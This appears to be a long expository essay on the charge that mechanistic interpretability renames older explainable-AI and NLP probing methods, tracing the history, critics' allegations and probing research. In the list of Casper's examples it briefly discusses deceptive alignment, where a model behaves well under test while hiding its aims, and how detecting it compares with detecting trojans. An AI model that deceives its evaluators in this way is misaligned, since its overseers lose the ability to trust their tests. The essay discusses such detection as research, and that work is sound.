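# The charge that mechanistic interpretability reinvents explainable AI methods under new names

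## Explainable AI, language-model interpretability and the word "mechanistic"

A neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts on example data until the network does its task well. No programmer chooses these numbers, so the people who build a network can inspect every weight and still not know why it labels a photograph "dog" or ends a sentence with one word rather than another. Interpretability research tries to answer such questions. Several groups of researchers work on it, and they started at different times, published in different places and gave their methods different names. Since about 2023, members of the older groups have complained that the newest group, whose members call their work mechanistic interpretability, repeats existing methods under new names.

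Several terms recur in this work. An activation is a number the network produces at an internal point while it processes an input. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A component is an internal part of the network, such as a neuron, a layer, or an attention head (in the transformer networks behind current language models, a part that draws information from other words in the text). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the network's activations alone, such as whether a word is a noun. Ablation means removing a component, or overwriting its activation, to see how the output changes. An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, or one component, contributed to an output.

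### Explainable AI

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace explainable AI (XAI) to companies and researchers who wanted to check AI systems before relying on them, especially in fields such as law and medicine. In Web of Science, a database of academic papers, they found two works on "explainable artificial intelligence" from 2017, 22 from 2018, and rapid growth after that.

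The best-known methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a single prediction of an already trained model without changing the model. LIME, from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation. SHAP, from 2017, divides a prediction among the input features using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which gives each feature its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. A saliency map marks each pixel of an image according to how strongly a small change in it would alter the output. Researchers usually compute this from the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel.

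LIME, and SHAP in its general form, need only the model's inputs and outputs. Computing a gradient requires access to the weights, but the result is still a score for each pixel, with no account of the steps in between. All three methods therefore attribute the output to features of the input. Feature attribution still dominates in practice. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explainability methods. Of these, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, and the respondents named 16 different techniques within that class.

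### Interpretability in computational linguistics

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech, asked instead what a network that learns from text comes to represent about language. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the first focused work to 2016. In one of the papers they list from that year, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested whether LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, learn grammatical dependencies such as the agreement between a verb and a distant subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, since both published in this tradition before mechanistic interpretability was known, but their history is the most detailed one available and is fairly generous to mechanistic interpretability researchers.

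Language-model interpretability grew as transformers took over language tasks after 2017 and people wanted to know how they worked. In slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on the analysis of neural language models, to November 2018. It quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in natural language processing. In July 2020 the ACL conference opened a main track for interpretability and analysis, which gave a regular place in the programme to work that had struggled to find an audience.

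These researchers occasionally borrowed saliency maps from computer vision, but they mostly looked inside the network. They trained probes on activations, studied which words attention heads attended to, measured the geometry of word vectors, and linked individual neurons to sentiment or syntax, sometimes intervening on the neurons to check. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic community uses all of these methods today.

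In 2020, few machine-learning researchers outside natural language processing were following interpretability work on language models. Machine learning research still focused largely on classifying images. Saphra analyzed that year's ICML papers and found that more than three times as many cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability research in computer vision was mostly about saliency methods.

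### The Circuits thread and the coining of the term

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, started the Circuits thread in March 2020. It ran until April 2021 as a series of short articles in the online journal Distill, with an open Slack channel for discussion. Distill introduced the project as an attempt to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons of one image classifier, InceptionV1, one by one.

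The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), presented three claims as speculative. The first was that networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations and often to single neurons. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that carry out recognisable algorithms. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. One example of a circuit is a car detector in InceptionV1. A neuron in a middle layer has strong connections from neurons in the previous layer that detect wheels and windows, and the weights are arranged so that it responds to wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top. A researcher can therefore work out from the weights roughly how the neuron recognises a car.

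Olah and colleagues also wrote that their claims about features and about similarity across networks were not wholly new, since others had suggested similar ideas. They did not say this about circuits, so working out a network's algorithm from its weights is the part of the programme that its founders presented as their own.

In tutorial slides titled *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the period), Olah (2020) asked whether researchers could reverse engineer neural networks, and added that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". He also offered two checks. Removing the neuron that detects heads and necks facing right caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right, and a short program that filled in the weights by hand could rebuild the network's curve detectors.

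Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with the term "mechanistic interpretability" and locate its first public use in the Circuits thread. Before that, Yonatan Belinkov, later a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote of internal "mechanisms" in his 2018 doctoral thesis. *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, records a post by one of its researchers on the AI Alignment Forum that June. The word "mechanistic" has a minor role in the opening essay of the Circuits thread. It appears in the note on contributions, which describes Olah's work from 2018 on as concerning "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

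In a November 2024 interview, printed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah uses saliency maps to explain what the name was meant to exclude. He says a good saliency map may show which part of a picture led a model to identify a dog, but not what algorithm the model runs, and that "we started using the term mechanistic interpretability to try to draw that divide". In posts from the same year, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, he adds that he wanted colleagues who had lost faith in saliency maps to give his kind of work a second look. So he chose the name to separate circuit analysis from one family of XAI methods in vision. His explanations of the name don't address probing or the other methods of NLP interpretability, and in the interview he remarks that one might see work on probing as part of mechanistic interpretability.

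### From images to language

Several members of the Circuits group moved to the AI company Anthropic, where in December 2021 they began a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, on language models. Its first paper, by Elhage and colleagues, explicitly defined mechanistic interpretability for the first time, as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might turn compiled machine code back into readable source code.

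In June 2022, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extended the comparison. The weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a direction among the activations to a variable. Olah argues that a network accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by examining them all, and that saliency maps get around this by studying the neighbourhood of a single input. But the weights are a finite description of what the network does with every input, so someone who could read them would not have to go case by case. Olah adds that a weight means something only if one knows what the activations it connects represent, so the activations must first be separated into parts that a person can understand one at a time.

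The move to language brought the circuits programme into a field where others already had similar aims. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the outcome a historical accident. They argue that the mechanistic approach was important and new in computer vision, where interpretability meant saliency, but that in language it directly continued what NLP researchers had been doing since 2016. They also acknowledge real advances. Earlier studies had described the behaviour of individual attention heads, and Anthropic's 2022 work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

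On this account, the newcomers did bring a separate culture. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, often because they believed that advanced language models could threaten human existence and that understanding the models better might reduce the danger. Until the middle of 2023, they shared most of their findings on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Few papers went to academic venues or even preprint servers. Some people in the alignment community, which works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, argued against publishing at all because they thought the results could speed up dangerous capabilities.

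This arrangement made it easy for each side to miss the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest, when many did not know the forums hosted such work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched academic databases for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only scattered works up to 2022. They found 23 from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning" that year. They attribute the low counts partly to the forums and blogs, which the databases do not index, and partly to researchers who worked on the same topics without using the name.

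### Four senses of "mechanistic"

People now apply the word "mechanistic" to very different things, so Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses, two based on what a study does and two on who does it.

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, showing how intermediate steps produce all or part of the output. Induction heads are an example. A language model that has processed the text "ABABA" tends to predict "B" next because some attention heads search for an earlier "A" while others attend to whatever came after it. This sense excludes tests that compare only inputs with outputs, and studies that only find a correlation between an activation and some property of the text. Some researchers on causality would accept only an explanation that covers the whole path from input to output. The induction-head explanation would fall short of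 that standard, since it would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to its prediction.

The broad technical sense of "mechanistic" covers any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it makes a causal claim. The logit lens, which first appeared on LessWrong in 2020, is an example. It skips the remaining layers by passing an intermediate layer's activations directly through the network's final output step, and treats the result as a provisional guess at the next word. This alone does not show that later layers use the guess. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow to the broad technical sense may have been inevitable, because no one can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts.

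In its narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic" refers to a community. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as mechanistic in this sense if its lead authors came into the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL community. Neel Nanda's writing illustrates this usage. His 2022 guide for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines the field technically, as reverse engineering learned weights into algorithms that people can understand. But to distinguish it from other interpretability work, he wrote that it "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as mechanistic, but not ROME, a method for editing facts in language models that relies on activation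 patching. This classification would be hard to derive from a definition based on method.

The broad cultural sense of "mechanistic" covers all interpretability research on AI, and on language models in particular. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the NLP tradition, include their own community under the label when they title their discussion of this sense "We are all mechanistic now". In this sense, even a study that only compares inputs with outputs would count as mechanistic, although the narrow technical sense excludes it by definition.

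The same work can be mechanistic in one sense and not in another. In 2019 Voita and colleagues reported a causal relationship between attention and syntax, so their study may qualify in the narrow technical sense, but it does not qualify in the narrow cultural sense because they worked in NLP. If a member of the forum community publishes a catalogue of a model's internal features without intervening on the model, the catalogue qualifies in the cultural sense but not the technical one. Two people who disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability is new may therefore both be right, because one may be thinking of a standard of evidence and the other of a group of authors.

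### Two senses of "explainable AI"

"Explainable AI" is also ambiguous, though researchers have discussed this less. Moshkovitz and colleagues use it broadly, for all methods that help people understand, after training, how a model behaves and why it produces its outputs. Their list runs from LIME and SHAP to mechanistic interpretability. It includes sparse autoencoders, which many people regard as the mechanistic community's signature method and which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. They exclude only models that are transparent by design, such as short decision rules.

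With this definition they examined 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations, in which they include sparse autoencoders, made up 31%, mechanistic interpretability 19%, and feature attribution and saliency maps 18%, with some papers in more than one group. The figures are rough, because a language model sorted the papers and they compared its answers with their own on only 25 questions, finding 88% agreement. They also searched for the word "interpretability" to catch papers that call themselves mechanistic. Even so, on the wide reading, methods that come from or belong to mechanistic interpretability now account for a large part of XAI at these conferences, possibly more than the attribution methods that made the field well known.

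Other authors use "explainable AI" for those attribution methods and define mechanistic work against them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka introduce mechanistic interpretability as a research programme within XAI, but a few pages later they describe it "as opposed to explainability methods, such as feature attribution", with LIME and SHAP as the examples. The newsletter Mindful Modeler, written from the XAI side, also separates it from LIME and SHAP because it studies a network's internals, but sees little need for a new category because many of its methods would count as "model-specific interpretability". Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead propose a definition strict enough to set mechanistic interpretability apart from every other approach. It admits only explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes through its mechanisms, and could turn out false.

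Moshkovitz and colleagues do not use the wide sense consistently either. They criticise XAI for producing explanations that rarely help anyone act, but exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers would describe their own work in much the same way.

The complaint that mechanistic interpretability reinvents explainable AI depends on what "explainable AI" (XAI) means. If it means all research on explaining models, mechanistic interpretability is part of XAI, and the complaint is that one part of the field has ignored the rest. If it means LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, the complaint seems weak except in the case of gradient-based attribution, because Olah chose the name to distinguish the work from saliency maps and most of the older methods that resemble mechanistic ones come from NLP. Gradient-based attribution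 is the technique behind many saliency maps, and mechanistic researchers have since adopted it.

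## What the critics allege and how to test it

### Casper's list

Stephen Casper made the most detailed early version of the complaint in February 2023, in the fifth part of his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a twelve-part series of essays on LessWrong. Casper was a doctoral student at MIT who worked on interpretability and adversarial attacks, and he was close to the people he was criticising. He claimed that what he called the AI safety interpretability community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research that already existed elsewhere. By this community he meant researchers at a fairly small number of organisations who know one another and meet on the AI Alignment Forum.

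Casper had recently co-written *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of methods for interpreting the insides of neural networks. Of its 21 subsections, one covered circuits and four drew substantially on work from the safety community. This shows that the community occupied a small part of the field, at least as the survey divided it, but not that the community had repeated work from the other 17 subsections. Casper also reported that he had often heard members of the community advise junior researchers to start on projects rather than read much of the literature, and that some called everyone else's work "traditional interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe later made the similar observation that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

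Casper's examples were these:

- Working out the algorithm inside a network is a form of program synthesis, program induction or programming-language translation, all established and difficult fields.
- Searching for the parts of a network that one can scrub away without harming its performance is a form of network compression.
- "Polysemanticity" and "superposition", the community's words for neurons and layers that mix several concepts, cover much the same ground as "entanglement", an older term in deep learning.
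- Softmax linear units, a 2022 technique from Anthropic for reducing this mixing, make neurons in a layer compete with each other, which some older networks already did.
- Contrast consistent search, which trains a classifier on activations to predict when a model's statements are false, is a kind of probing under another name.
- Detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test and hides aims it would act on later, is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, harmful behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that a rare input sets off.

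He also thought the community did too little work on networks designed to be easier to interpret, but that complaint is separate from the charge of reinvention.

The examples vary in strength, and the ones about program synthesis and trojans are weak as cases of reinvention. Casper divides mechanistic work into proposing a hypothesis about a network's algorithm and testing it. He thinks researchers can make progress on testing, but that proposing is the hard part. Starting from a description of the task is program synthesis, starting from examples of inputs and outputs is program induction, and starting from the weights is translating between languages. All three are hard to automate, so he argues that success on small tasks, where a person can guess the algorithm, gives little reason to expect success on large ones. Researchers outside the community had already extracted decision trees from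 networks and turned networks into short symbolic programs.

One commenter thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another pointed out that Olah and Nanda had long compared their work to reverse engineering compiled software, a comparison Casper hadn't discussed. Casper replied that they had offered an analogy but no methods. When he discussed the point again in May 2023 with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast on AI safety research, Filan objected that an interpretability researcher has the task, the examples and the weights, which should make the job easier. Casper agreed that this helps in practice but knew of no theoretical result showing that it removes the difficulty. The claim that survives is that mechanistic researchers neglected a related field, which is different from copying its methods under a new name.

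Casper himself weakened the trojan example by noting that many people in the community understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans. He treated deception and trojans as nearly equivalent by defining deception broadly, as any bad behaviour that unusual inputs trigger and ordinary testing misses, whether or not the model is actively hiding it. A commenter rejected that definition, arguing that deception depends on how a model reasons and need not produce sharply different behaviour in response to a cue.

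### Complaints from NLP researchers

NLP researchers made the complaint more briefly, mostly on social media in 2023 and 2024. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected the messages and reprinted them with permission.

Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models through their internal representations, but objected that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years, including direct precedents and improved baselines. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that other people had already published many of the claims in a post that used autoencoders. He suspected the autoencoder was unnecessary for many of the findings, and called the failure to acknowledge earlier work "not atypical". Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". In 2024 Tim Davidson described the mechanistic community as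 rediscovering manifolds with non-trivial topologies (shapes with loops or holes in them). He found this exciting and concerning, and recommended earlier work that would let people "skip some steps".

Michael Saxon blamed a group of language-model researchers who do not engage with the ACL literature, but he also blamed publication rules. He thought the rules made it harder for early-career NLP researchers to post and publicise preprints than for those who published mainly at machine-learning and vision conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the ACL's preprint policy discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to its venues, and note that this obstacle no longer exists.

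These messages are at most a few sentences long, and none compares an old method with a new one in detail. Belinkov, Andreas and Ravfogel had all published the kind of work they found missing, so they knew the older literature well and also had an interest in seeing it cited. Belinkov's and Ravfogel's complaints are at least specific enough to check.

Saphra and Wiegreffe make the fullest case from this side. They write that current research often reinvents the methods of NLP interpretability, rediscovers its findings and repeats its arguments. Researchers are again debating whether a correlation between an activation and a concept shows that the model uses the concept, and how much freedom an interpretation method should have. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka agree that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability, though many people now class it as a mechanistic method. They are more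 optimistic about the consequences, and think the clash led both communities to re-evaluate and combine their methods.

### Complaints from explainable AI

People often say that mechanistic interpretability doesn't yet have a paradigm, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a field's shared concepts, methods and standards. In June 2025 Lee Sharkey, a mechanistic interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it has always had one, because it took almost everything from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of cognition through networks of simple units. Researchers look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, for example, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959 to show what particular neurons in the brain respond to. Neuroscientists had also described neurons that respond to several unrelated things,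 a property they called "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998. Sharkey therefore agreed that the field's ideas were old, but traced them mainly to neuroscience rather than to explainable AI.

One commenter asked why this history left out explainable AI and interpretable machine learning, apart from researchers linked to the rationalist online community around LessWrong. The commenter also found it questionable that Olah had coined a term to distance his work from explanation methods with known weaknesses, when mechanistic methods kept failing in the same ways. The commenter's main example was the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

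The complaint about the history is partly wrong. Sharkey's account begins around 2012 with studies of image classifiers by people outside the mechanistic interpretability community, and he cites a paper by Karen Simonyan and colleagues that Saphra and Wiegreffe list as a source of gradient-based saliency. But he leaves out LIME, SHAP and the probing studies in NLP. The complaint about shared failures has more support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, warns that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind a behaviour and that circuits can be difficult to validate. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe explainable AI methods in general as unreliable, highly sensitive to arbitrary design choices, or misused in practice.

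Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) criticise attribution methods and sparse autoencoders for the same fault, though they don't allege reinvention. Of the 617 papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. They argue that deep learning could advance faster than its theory because predictions measurably improved, while explainability research has no comparable sign of progress. Without one, it's difficult to tell whether a new method improves on an old one or merely differs from it, which makes reinvention harder to detect.

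*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) mentions the two communities' history only in a footnote, which refers readers to Saphra and Wiegreffe. According to the footnote, academic labs increasingly do mechanistic work, and the field has recently split again into an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp interested mostly in targeted interventions.

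### Four allegations

The critics often do not separate four allegations that need different evidence. The priority allegation is that someone had already published the method or finding. The credit allegation is that the newer authors did not cite the earlier work. The naming allegation is that a new term hides the connection, so people who search for one term miss the papers that use the other. The wasted effort allegation is that the split leads researchers to repeat experiments, make known mistakes or overlook better tools.

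Any of these can be true without the others. Under Casper's post, a commenter suggested that causal scrubbing, a procedure for testing explanations of a network's computation, overlapped with earlier research by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. One of the method's developers replied that they had known that research well and forgotten to cite it, but thought their own method was importantly different. If that is right, the critic was correct that the earlier research deserved credit but wrong that it had already introduced the method.

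| Critic | Priority | Credit | Naming | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | Much work on superposition is not very novel | Early papers barely discuss entanglement research | New terms isolate research groups | Redundant work, neglect of useful methods |
| Belinkov | Direct precedents exist | Paper ignores five years of work | – | Paper misses improved baselines |
| Ravfogel | Others published many of the claims | Post omits much previous work | – | – |
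| Andreas | Researchers keep reinventing probing | – | – | – |
| Saxon | – | No real engagement with ACL papers | – | – |
| Davidson | Rediscovery of known structures | – | – | Steps the community could have skipped |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | Reinvention of methods and findings | Unfamiliarity with work before 2021 | "Mechanistic" masks a division between communities | Duplicate research |
| Commenter on Sharkey's post | – | History omits explainable AI | Olah's term creates distance from older methods | Repeat of known failures |

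Claims about priority and credit are the easiest to make in a short message and the easiest to check, since both rest on comparisons between papers. There is much less evidence that the division harms research. Saphra and Wiegreffe assert that it duplicates effort but don't measure how much, and Casper mostly offers his own experience.

### Replies to Casper

One commenter told Casper that two groups often work on the same idea under different names and that this needn't be bad, because their slightly different perspectives can stimulate each other and separate names can mark separate interpretations of the same formal content. Casper answered that isolation usually does harm. He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally, and that researchers on disentanglement had produced several valuable methods for making networks easier to interpret while the safety community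 had not. The commenter then distinguished groups that use different words within one research community from a group that is cut off and wastes resources as a result. To show the latter, the commenter said, Casper needed cases in which someone claimed as new a result that a named earlier paper already contained, or in which a new term caused avoidable confusion.

The same commenter said that academics joke about colleagues who complain that a paper didn't cite their favourite work. With hindsight, a determined reader can find a precursor to almost any paper, so the results and details are what matter. The commenter doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's papers using similar experiments. Casper conceded that missing citations alone weren't the problem. He objected that the early Distill articles had started a line of research that caused confusion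 and redundant work, but he had less evidence for this than for the missing citations.

Filan also pressed Casper on credit, pointing out that one of the original papers on superposition discusses its relationship to disentanglement, and that the paper on softmax linear units mentions lateral inhibition, the older name for competition between neurons. Casper agreed that the citations existed but thought the discussion could have been better. He said he was criticizing the community as a whole, whose members hear a lot about one technique from Anthropic and little about the alternatives. He included himself, since nobody can read everything. He also mentioned a list he had made of 21 or 22 papers with results useful to engineers, most of them from outside the community, but called it subjective and incomplete.

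Another commenter strongly downvoted the post, arguing that reframing an old idea can be productive. People don't work out every consequence of what they know or take in everything they are told, so a new phrasing can help them quickly reach conclusions they would otherwise miss. Rederiving a known result also teaches people how to derive such results. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but saw no sign that it had been in his own examples. He thought the vocabulary of superposition had cut a generation of researchers off from earlier work, and that ignorance of program synthesis had encouraged unproductive work on toy problems.

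On the podcast three months later he was milder. He told Filan that renaming is not bad in itself. His example was that Turing machines and the lambda calculus are equivalent definitions of computation, and people arguably learned more by studying both. The example also supports his worry about isolation. Alan Turing proved them equivalent in the same paper that introduced his machines, so researchers could carry results from one to the other from the start.

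Sharkey thinks that greater familiarity with neuroscience might have saved mechanistic researchers some time, but not a huge amount, and that mechanistic interpretability has largely overtaken neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas. His estimate can't settle how much time they would have saved by knowing NLP interpretability or explainable AI better, because methods from those fields already run on artificial networks and would need much less adaptation.

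### Four questions for each case

These exchanges suggest four questions to ask about any alleged reinvention.

*Is the computation the same?* Answering this means comparing each method's inputs, procedure and outputs. A looser comparison will nearly always find a match. A commenter with a background in neuroscience made this point after Sharkey compared ablation in language models with destroying or cooling brain tissue, writing that turning something up or down to see what happens is the most basic manipulation in almost every science.

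*What did the newer work add?* Researchers can contribute with an old procedure if they apply it to a much larger model, add a causal test, or explain an effect that others had only described. Yoav Artzi, another NLP researcher whom Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, argued that an ability reported in language models was probably not new, since it reminded him of a 2014 paper on word meanings, but that current models probably do it much better.

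*Did the paper cite the precursor?* A citation can be just a name in a list, or it can come with a discussion of what the earlier researchers found and how their method differs. It also matters whether the complaint is about a paper or its readers. Casper and Filan agreed that the authors had cited related work but disagreed about whether the community knew that work.

The hardest question is what later work gained from the link to older work, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the two groups had been in contact from the start. The closest evidence comes from cases in which mechanistic researchers took up an older method, baseline or warning and got a better result or withdrew a mistaken one. Cases in which they knew the older work and got nothing useful from it count against a benefit.

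## Probing classifiers, truth directions and steering vectors

When Andreas joked in 2023 that researchers were reinventing probing again, people had been training probes on language models for about seven years and had spent much of that time arguing about what a successful probe shows. A newcomer could therefore reinvent the method or repeat earlier mistakes.

### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. They run the model on sentences whose words already carry grammatical labels, record the activations at one layer for each word, and train the probe to match activations to labels while the model's own weights stay fixed. If h is the list of activations for one word, a linear probe computes

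softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b. Ah + b gives one score for each part of speech, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A yes-or-no property needs only the simpler formula σ(θ · h + b), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. θ contains one weight for each entry of h and defines a direction in the space of activations. The further h lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to "yes". The truth directions and steering vectors of later research are directions of this kind.

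In his critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. In 2016 several groups applied the idea more widely. Yossi Adi and colleagues used "auxiliary prediction tasks" to test what vectors for whole sentences encode. Sara Veldhoen, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema used "diagnostic classifiers" to study how networks process hierarchical structure. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the "linear classifier probe", which Belinkov describes as the same idea applied to computer vision. They found that a linear probe could separate the classes more easily at each deeper layer. Researchers in two fields thus gave one method three names within a year, long before anyone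 accused mechanistic interpretability of renaming existing methods.

### What probing researchers already knew

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show what a network has learned. In 2018, a group led by Alexis Conneau and, separately, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman also trained probes on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and these probes still recovered a good deal of information. A random network passes on information about which words it received, and a probe can learn the rest from enough labelled examples.

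Researchers still run into this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy. The paper recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, and reports that for probes this removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

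Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a different check, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Knowledge of grammar can't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

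"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019) tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, by comparing their accuracy on real parts of speech with their accuracy on tags assigned to words at random. The difference is called selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but most of the second probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. The choice of measure also affected conclusions about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

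Other NLP researchers quickly disputed the design. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected that a control task gives "love" a single tag, when in English it can be a noun or a verb. They thought this made the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language. They suggested measuring how much information about the property is lost when a fixed function degrades the activations. According to Belinkov, later work showed that the two criteria are almost equivalent.

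A control task tests whether a probe relies on memorisation, but not whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property was the same in every example, and so useless for the task. Probes could still sometimes read that property from the activations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it found from the activations, and repeated this with new probes to erase what remained. They then had the model predict words from the altered activations. If it had relied on the property, its predictions should have become worse. They found that how easily a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much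 removing it affected the predictions.

In his review, Belinkov drew on these findings to recommend that researchers report lower and upper bounds for a probe's accuracy, use a suitable control, and intervene on the activations if they want to claim that the model uses a property. He also warned that a probe can find only properties that someone has thought to look for. The review is about a dozen pages long and was available to anyone who took up probing in 2022.

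### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a model represents as true even when its output is false. Unlike an ordinary probe, CCS needs no labelled examples, which is useful because people may not know the right labels for the questions they most want to ask.

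It starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question the researchers write one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. Then they train a linear probe, σ(θ · h + b), which gives each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The training loss has two terms:

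- The consistency term, (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation.
- The confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is zero when the probe is certain that one of the two versions is false.

A useless probe can minimise either term alone. A probe that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and one that always answers 0 gets a perfect confidence score. With the terms added, these probes have losses of 0.25 and 1 per question, while a probe that gives one version 1 and the other 0 has a loss of 0. Training minimises the average over all questions. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tested both and reported the better one.

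CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for their bias toward one option, and 83.7% for an ordinary supervised probe. The result that attracted the most interest came from misleading prompts. After a series of absurdly wrong answers, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, and a series of correct answers had a similar effect on them. Burns and colleagues noted that the strangeness of the prompt might explain the drop.

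Casper thought the approach promising but objected to its new name, preferring "contrastive probing". He would have called the method self-supervised, since it needs pairs of true and false statements, and he said the paper ignored the literature on probing.

He was right about the literature. The CCS paper's reference list omits Alain and Bengio, Adi, Hupkes, Hewitt and Liang, Elazar, and Belinkov, and its related-work section covers prompting and truthfulness. The list does include a 2016 paper on gender bias in word vectors and Ronald Fisher's 1936 paper on classifying things by several measurements, so the omission wasn't a general neglect of older work. Other papers soon cited the missing work. For example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites both Alain and Bengio and the CCS paper.

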